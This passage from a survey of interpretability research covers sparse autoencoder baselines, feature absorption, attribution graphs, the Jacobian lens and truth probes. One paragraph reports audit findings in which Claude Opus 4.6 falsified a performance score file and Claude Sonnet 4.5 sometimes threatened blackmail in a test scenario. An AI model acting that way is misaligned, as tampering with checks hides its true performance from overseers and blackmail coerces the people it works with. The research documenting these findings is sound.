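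The latents of the trained models and the randomised copies differ more than their scores do. One latent from a randomised copy fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Another fires on "Christian" both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in "Christian leaders". Both would fail the test of invariance to wording. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in the randomised copies it was smaller and did not grow. Some latents in the trained model fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions, which suggests that they track something beyond a word.

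Descriptions can overstate what latents represent in trained models too. One latent in the trained Pythia-6.9B is described as covering economic concepts, development and business, but in its strongest examples it fires on the word "Development", once together with "Authority".

The experiment therefore shows that we can't infer from a high interpretability score alone that the network learned the feature. It does not affect Bricken's argument from downstream effects, because a random network predicts poorly whatever one does to its activations. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A single token often carries the concept in language, so the concept can be present in a random network's activations without any training, whereas a chess concept such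 as a fork depends on the whole position. Tests on concepts that no single token carries therefore tell us more about what training added.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

A different control leaves the language model alone and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three ways. They fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. They fixed the encoder instead, so that chance decided which inputs each latent favours. In a softer version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.)

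The table gives Korznikov and colleagues' results for one type of autoencoder, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. The probing score is how accurately a property, such as the sentiment or language of a text, can be predicted from a single latent, and guessing gives 0.50.

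| | Fully trained | Decoder nearly fixed | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the version with a nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders on the standard measures. This is generous, because they compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. Across several layers, models and types of autoencoder, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, though each figure comes from only three training runs.

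The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. If u is a feature of the network, the direction has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent may not need to be that close to a feature to represent it. Automated interpretability also depends on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and its training was not restricted.

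The fixed encoder is the more troubling baseline. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so it does not match a trained autoencoder well on that measure. Yet its best single latents predict properties with an accuracy of 0.64, and their advantage over guessing is more than 60% of the trained autoencoder's. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any property by chance.

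The causal editing test has a similar weakness. Researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", and the edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its inhabitants speaking French. A training procedure chooses which latents to swap, and it can find a combination that works even if none of the latents has a clear meaning by itself. A good score therefore doesn't show that a latent's label predicts its effect. Bricken's team tested this more directly by having Claude predict each feature's effects from its explanation, with moderate success.

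With artificial data, one can compare an autoencoder's latents with the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents. When all directions were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions (with a similarity above 0.8), whereas TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK's result shows that the directions could be recovered, but the other autoencoders learned different ones that still reconstructed the activations reasonably well.

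When the team made some directions much rarer than others, as in real text, the share of directions TopK found fell to 43%, and the other three methods found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary may therefore miss a network's knowledge of obscure places or people. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real networks, since on Gemma its randomised versions again came close to the trained one.

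These results cast doubt on the claim that good scores show a dictionary to be the network's own set of features. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment on the method itself.

### The same activations, different dictionaries

If a network had one correct set of features and autoencoders could find it, retraining an autoencoder should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations of Pythia-160M in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents in one dictionary with those in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at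 least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduces the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents have clear meanings, although on average they are harder to interpret than the matched ones. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary, at a similarity of 0.10, fires on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

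A dictionary's stability depends on how it is designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that the older ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, and that longer training increased agreement while larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Bricken's team also used a fairly small ReLU dictionary when they matched features across two transformers, so their good results may not extend to the larger dictionaries that came later.

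Features also differ between dictionaries of different sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). To test for completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information that the smaller dictionary already had.

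In GPT-2 small, 657 of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On texts where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger one. So a small dictionary omits some features altogether, rather than just summarizing a large one more coarsely.

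A large dictionary has the opposite fault of combining features that could stay separate. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape using two at a time, but a larger autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and each has strength 1, two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (blue + square)/√2 with strength √2 gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent even if the network handles colour and shape independently.

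To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the parts of a latent, a language model identified the right latent among five candidates 73% of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a latent for Einstein may contain something specific to him that the list leaves out. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Even so, making dictionaries bigger seems unlikely to fix both faults, since larger ones add new combinations along with the information that smaller ones miss.

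### A latent that misses "short"

An autoencoder may also describe a real feature wrongly. In feature absorption, a broad latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover, which reduces the sparsity penalty in the same way as in the blue square example. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced a case in detail in Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders published by Google DeepMind. They asked the model for the first letter of a word, a task where the correct answer is never in doubt, after showing it examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T".

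Latent 6510 in an early layer looks like a feature for words that start with S. It classifies such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations correctly classifies it as starting with S. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead.

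Chanin and colleagues compared both latents with the probe's direction for initial S. Latent 1085 has a similarity of 0.12 with it, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction. Ablating latent 1085 damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from latent 1085 before ablating it, so the information about the first letter was in the latent for "short".

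Here a latent's label does not reveal its causal effect. If we labelled latent 1085 by the texts on which it fires, we would call it a feature for the word "short" and have no reason to expect that it supplies the letter S. Relying on latent 6510 would lead us to conclude that the model does not represent the first letter of "short". Both conclusions would be wrong, because the network has a working direction for initial S.

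The sparsity penalty causes absorption, not something peculiar to spelling. In a toy example with four features at right angles, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When Chanin and colleagues made one feature occur only with another, absorption appeared, but the two features that remained independent were unaffected. Absorption also occurred in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A latent for European capitals could similarly fail to activate on Paris, the capital that texts mention most.

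### Autoencoders against plain probes

Perhaps a dictionary with these faults is still useful. If latents were close to the units a network computes with, a classifier built from them should outperform an ordinary linear probe, especially when the test texts differ from the training texts. An ordinary probe may pick up accidental features of its training set, while a good dictionary would give the classifier cleaner inputs.

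In practice this advantage has been hard to find. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on latents with strong alternatives. The latents at first seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, and for classifying passages of several tokens, but simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results. The team's accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that probes on latents did not consistently beat the alternatives even in difficult conditions, where one might have expected them to help. It also notes that better reconstruction may not reliably predict better performance on the tasks researchers care about.

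Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on requests unlike those in the training data. Probes on autoencoder latents did worse than linear probes on the raw activations. Because of this and similar work, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority in 2025.

These comparisons are less damaging to the claim that some latents are real than they may appear. A linear probe learns from labels for the one property it has to detect, whereas an autoencoder has to describe everything in the activations with a limited number of latents and no labels. The autoencoder could do worse because its reconstruction drops information or because it spreads the property over many latents. Either would count against the claim that the latents are complete. The results do weaken the argument that latents must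 be the network's own units because they generalise better. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other purposes, and an obvious candidate is finding properties that nobody thought to label.

### Better autoencoders and better evidence

Defenders can reply that these faults belong to particular designs. *Tree SAE* is designed to learn the hierarchy among features, so that a specific latent need not displace a general one. Matryoshka autoencoders also build in a hierarchy. On Korznikov's artificial data, they recovered slightly more of the moderately common directions but missed some of the most common. TopK autoencoders did best on that data, but their features vary more across training runs than those of the older design. So far, designs that improve on one measure have often done worse on another.

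In Chanin's toy example of absorption, the broad latent still had the right decoder direction, but its encoder kept it from firing when the narrower feature was present. Such a mismatch between encoder and decoder directions could help researchers detect absorption and work out which features are special cases of others. It would not prove absorption by itself, because the two directions can also differ harmlessly, as they do for closely related features.

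Another reply is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations, or to use transcoders, which decompose the step from a layer's input to its output. This has some appeal because training changes the weights, while activations also reflect structure already in the text. These methods need random baselines too. Korznikov and colleagues say their procedure would work for transcoders, but they have not tried it.

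The most convincing evidence for a single latent is still an intervention that has the effect you would predict from its label. Ablation and pinning both provide this evidence for the Arabic feature. The evidence doesn't depend on the rest of the dictionary, so two autoencoders could differ in most of their latents and still each contain one that passes the test. But passing wouldn't show that the latent's direction is exactly the one the network uses, because a direction that partly overlaps with the right one can have much the same effect.

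There is therefore good evidence that some features are real, but only for latents that someone has tested individually. The evidence suggests that the features are not a unique set, at least for current autoencoders, and suggests more strongly that they are not a complete one. A network may encode a fact even if the dictionary has no latent for it, as it encodes the first letter of "short". Training a linear probe on that fact would be a better check than looking for a latent.

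## Do features in large models stand for concepts, and does the model compute with them?

The Arabic feature could work by detecting characters. A landmark feature would be harder to explain that way if it fired on English text, Greek text and photographs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported features of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released earlier that year. Until then, researchers had used sparse autoencoders only on much smaller language models.

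### One bridge in several languages

The team trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many features in the larger autoencoders were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million working features.

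One of these fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well the feature's label fitted about 1,000 of the tokens on which it was active, and the label fitted the strongest activations closely. Weaker activations included similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers then tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activity of all. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. (Sonnet itself accepts images.)

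This is much stronger evidence of invariance to wording than anything from the one-layer model. The Russian and Greek names share no letters with the Korean one, and a photograph contains no words. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with neurons, not with an untrained copy of Sonnet, but there is no obvious reason why an untrained network would represent unrelated tokens and images with a common direction. Heap and colleagues found that latents in randomised networks mostly responded to particular tokens.

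The feature might still respond to associated vocabulary, since Wikipedia's opening sentences also mention San Francisco and California. The study has no test like the French café in Osaka, such as a passage about another bridge that uses the same vocabulary. It also tests only half of decodability, because the ratings measure false alarms, but the team found it difficult to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present.

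In a steering experiment that pinned the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. This fits the feature's label, but the feature never reaches that strength on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show how Sonnet uses it when answering a normal question.

### Features for what a program does

Computer code is a good test because it involves many concepts that no single token expresses. One of Sonnet's features fires when a variable name is misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same typo appears in English directions to turn right. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at three times its maximum on correct code, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they held it at a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet predicted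 the output the code would have produced without the bug.

Another feature fires on the names of functions that add. The name "bar" gives no hint of what a function does, but the feature fires on it when the function adds two numbers and not when it multiplies them. In a harder comparison, two programs each contain one function that adds and one that multiplies, and differ only in which of them "bar" calls. The feature fires on "bar" only when it calls the function that adds. Both programs contain a plus sign, so a detector for plus signs would not distinguish them.

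The researchers also activated the feature while Sonnet evaluated foo(1, 2) for a function that multiplies its inputs. Sonnet answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The feature therefore does well on invariance to wording and on causal use, for a property that depends on the program's structure. However, this evidence comes from a handful of hand-written programs, and Templeton's team did not measure how often the feature errs on others.

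### Which features matter for an answer

To find features that Sonnet uses at normal strength, the researchers gave it the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. When the prompt was about the Lakers' biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. So a feature's importance depended on the question, not just on its connection with Bryant.

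The features that mattered most were not the most active. On the first prompt, the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mostly reflected the wording of the input or the upcoming output, perhaps because the interesting steps happened in layers the researchers had not studied.

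Their dictionaries also leave out many concepts. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary has features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text. With 12 million working features, a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a roughly even chance of getting its own feature. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features for the same chance. Sonnet may still encode rarer concepts through combinations of features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

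### How to build an attribution graph

Removing features one at a time shows which ones matter for an answer, but not how they affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed alongside the study and described in *Circuit Tracing*.

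The researchers first build a replacement model by training a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the feed-forward parts of the network. Each of the transcoder's sparse features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

The replacement does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. These patterns determine how much information each position takes from the others.

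With attention fixed, the direct influence of one active feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose a Dallas feature has a strength of 4 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5. It then adds 2 to the Texas feature's score. If everything else adds 3, the Dallas feature accounts for two fifths of the total score of 5. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each such contribution. The researchers remove the nodes and arrows that have little effect on the output, read the texts on which the remaining features fire, and group by hand the features that have similar meanings and roles.

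Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues inhibit or activate groups of features in Haiku itself. They fix the groups and their labels before measuring any results. The technique holds activations in the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features and makes those tests weaker than they look. They therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's answer.

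### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by working out the state first and also by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group that makes Haiku more likely to name a capital. Together, these two paths activate features that promote the word "Austin". The memorised link appears in the graph as a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

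The interventions mostly had the effects the graph predicts. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named the capital of another state. Inhibiting that group made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers asked the same question about Oakland and recorded the California features that replaced the Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento".

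A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The second step evidently finds the capital of whichever state it is given. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the Texas features are not just a record of an input or output word. The experiment meets the test of causal use and partly meets the test of structural correspondence, since the same step leads from Texas to Austin and from California to Sacramento. Substituting a place that was not an American state required larger changes, which suggests that the step is partly specialised.

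Haiku may only have chained two associations, one between Dallas and Texas and another between Texas and Austin. The experiment does not show that Haiku represents what it means for a city to be in a state. But chaining associations still differs from retrieving a familiar phrase, because it can let a model answer questions that never appeared in its training text.

*ADAG* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues, who found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. So the mechanism is not unique to Anthropic's models. Both findings relied on people to interpret the graphs, a step *ADAG* tries to automate.

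In another case, the intermediate concept was a disease. The prompt described a woman in her thirtieth week of pregnancy with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph led from her condition to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and from there to its other symptoms. Some of those features normally respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", which the prompt did not contain. When the researchers inhibited them, Haiku suggested decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits a disorder of the bile system, an alternative diagnosis that was also active in the graph.

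*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) contrasts this route, which it says resembles understanding, with a superficial one, but notes that the graph is approximate. It was a textbook case, and pregnancy and blood pressure contributed far more to the diagnosis than the other symptoms. In another case, Haiku sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but Lindsey's team could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

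### The same question in three languages

If Haiku computes with concepts, the same steps should work in any language it handles well. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each graph, features for small size and for opposites led to features for large size, while separate features tracked the language and helped select the right word. The researchers labelled 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed features that contributed little.

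They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These results show both that the features don't depend on wording and that the model uses them, which is stronger evidence than either finding alone. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as on their original prompt before the answer changed, so the circuit in the graph is probably incomplete.

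Haiku also shares features across languages on text other than this one question. The researchers recorded which features fired on paragraphs and on their translations, then divided the number that fired on both by the number that fired on either. In Haiku's middle layers, this fraction was well above the figure for unrelated paragraphs, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, particularly between English and Chinese. However, the shared features promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

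The evidence from smaller models is more mixed. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They used sentences that end with the name of the person who receives something, like the one about Alice and Bob, and traced the signals that cause attention to move information between positions. The models reused the same components across languages, but the signals between those components often differed by language. Related languages had more similar circuits.

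This difference may reflect the models' size, since Haiku also shared more features across languages than its smaller counterpart. But the methods also differ. Franco and colleagues explain why a model attends to particular tokens, whereas an attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed. In the circuit for opposites, one crucial interaction works by changing attention, so Lindsey's method cannot trace it. Haiku might therefore combine shared features with language-specific connections that the graphs miss.

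### Memorised tables and unexplained prompts

Haiku's arithmetic combines abstraction with rote memory. To add 36 and 59, it uses one path to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to find the last digit. The second path depends on a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95. When asked how it did the sum, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, but the graph shows no such procedure.

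The same table feature also fires in texts with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, because the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. Haiku thus uses one memorised fact for different subjects, so it must recognise that working out a journal's date requires addition. This fits Andreas's expectation that networks mix surface patterns with deeper modelling.

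Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs they published are successes, and they believe that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in Haiku. The rest includes the error nodes, the causes of attention and the many minor contributions they removed. A later review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, describes the tools as imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions. One good case is enough to show that Haiku can compute with an intermediate concept, but the published graphs can't show how often it does so because they aren't a representative sample.

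### Recognising a name

Some features track whether a name is familiar to the model, which is partly a fact about the model's training. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities. According to Lindsey and colleagues, interventions showed that these features help determine whether a model treats a question about an entity as one it can answer.

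Lindsey's team found a mechanism of this kind in Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku generated a reply that it could find no record of him. Features that promote such a reply seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress these default features, and Haiku outputs "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku output a made-up sport. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes output words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

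The mechanism can also explain a naturally occurring mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, although Haiku did not have the answer. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

The model causally uses these features, but what they represent is less clear. Familiarity may depend largely on how often a name occurs in the training text, which would make it a useful surface statistic. The Karpathy case supports this reading, because the features tracked whether the name was familiar and not whether an answer was available. The circuit is also incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not stop Haiku from answering about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much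 stronger than natural activations.

### Concepts the model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method that starts from the model's vocabulary instead of a learned dictionary. It assigns each token a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text.

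The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in an activation on the activations of the last layer. Gurnee's team averages it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix Jₗ for each layer l. The average leaves out what an activation happens to do in a single context and keeps what it tends to do in general. To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jₗ h))

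Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities describe the activation in words. Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at once, and the J-space is the set of activations that such sparse combinations can form.

The lens method labels each direction, so nobody has to guess what it means. But it selects directions for their effect on the output, which dictionary learning does not do. Getting the model to write "spider" by adding the "spider" direction would therefore show very little, so a good test has to change a different word.

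Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes tests of this kind on Claude. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude answered 6. In another experiment, they replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in the same way for four questions. Claude's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and yuan for the currency.

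The country experiment comes close to the ideal causal test for the Paris direction, in which one edit changes several facts consistently. If Claude had used a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit should have changed at most one answer. The experiment is also evidence of structural correspondence, because Claude uses one representation in four different relations. The published examples of the lens's output are striking, such as "ERROR" appearing while Claude reads code with an unmarked bug, but they were selected, so they don't measure how accurately the lens decodes concepts.

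The researchers also applied the lens to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, during an audit before its release. The model was told to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. While the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". This suggests that the model encoded what kind of act it was performing, though Anthropic reports no intervention for this case. In another scenario, designed to elicit blackmail from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet normally didn't attempt blackmail, but it sometimes threatened it after the researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words. Here a representation of the whole situation, rather than of one object in it, affected what the model did.

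The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues say it gives an approximate and incomplete picture. They also compare the J-space with the global workspace, a theory of conscious access in the brain. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, and their questions influenced the study while it was in progress. The experiments on spiders and countries do not depend on the comparison.

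The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout a text, Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. But it still wrote fluently, judged sentiment and found facts in passages about as well as before, so most of what Claude does with language relies on something other than the J-space.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Claude evidently encodes the language in more than one way, and different tasks use different versions. So even when an edit shows that a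 model computes with a concept, other behaviour may rely on a separate representation of the same fact.

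## What is the evidence for a truth direction?

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge tracks what a text is about. Truth is a different kind of property because it depends on the facts as well as the text. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" have the same subject and grammar, but only the first is true. If one direction in a network's activations separated true statements from false ones on many subjects, that would suggest the network stores facts about the world and relates new statements to them. But "Paris" occurs more often with "France" than with "Spain", so such a direction might only track how familiar or probable a sentence is.

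Between 2022 and 2024, several teams reported evidence of a truth direction. Much of it came from short, simple statements and a few models, and later researchers have treated these results as claims to test.

### A classifier for unseen topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a language model needs to register whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next. After the claim that the sun orbits the Earth, a text may well add that this is an old misconception, whereas after the correct claim it is more likely to move on to the other planets. (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later built a one-layer transformer in which a truth direction arises for a similar reason.)

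To test the idea, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34 instead of 1. They ran the statements through two open models from Meta, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA 2 7B, and recorded the activations at one layer. They then trained a small neural network to classify each statement as true or false from its activations. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training, so it could not succeed by having learned which statements on that topic were true.

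On average, the classifier labelled 71% of statements correctly from OPT's activations and 83% from LLaMA's, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are for the best of five layers, chosen by test accuracy, which inflates them slightly. In LLaMA, accuracy ranged from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on activations from BERT, so it is not easy to tell from the wording of a statement whether it is true. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, also gave about 54% accuracy.

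Azaria and Mitchell also compared the classifier with the probability that OPT assigned to each sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", because each added word lowers a sentence's probability, and unusual words lower it more. The classifier rated the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). But it gave only 0.05 to the true sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player.

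The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Its accuracy was at most 64% with the standard cut-off, and rose to 71% after the researchers used some of the sentences to set a stricter one. With the standard cut-off, it labelled about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that it labelled anything plausible as true, which is what one would expect if it partly tracked familiarity.

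Their classifier also isn't linear. It has three hidden layers between the activation and the answer, so it might compute the answer itself, as Andreas worries a deep probe could. Its capacity to do so seems limited, since it could fit only 62.5% of its training data when Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. Even so, the experiment shows only that the activations contain information about truth, not that the information lies along a direction.

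### A statement and its negation

People can label only what they know, so a probe trained on their labels may learn what people believe rather than what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find truth without labels. They relied on the fact that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

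Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from yes–no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question, it forms two texts: x⁺ answers "Yes", in effect asserting that cats are mammals, and x⁻ answers "No", denying it. The method then subtracts the average activation of all the x⁺ texts from the activation of each x⁺ text, and does the same for the x⁻ texts. Without this step, the easiest difference to find between the two sets would be whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No".

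A linear probe then converts each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the average of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

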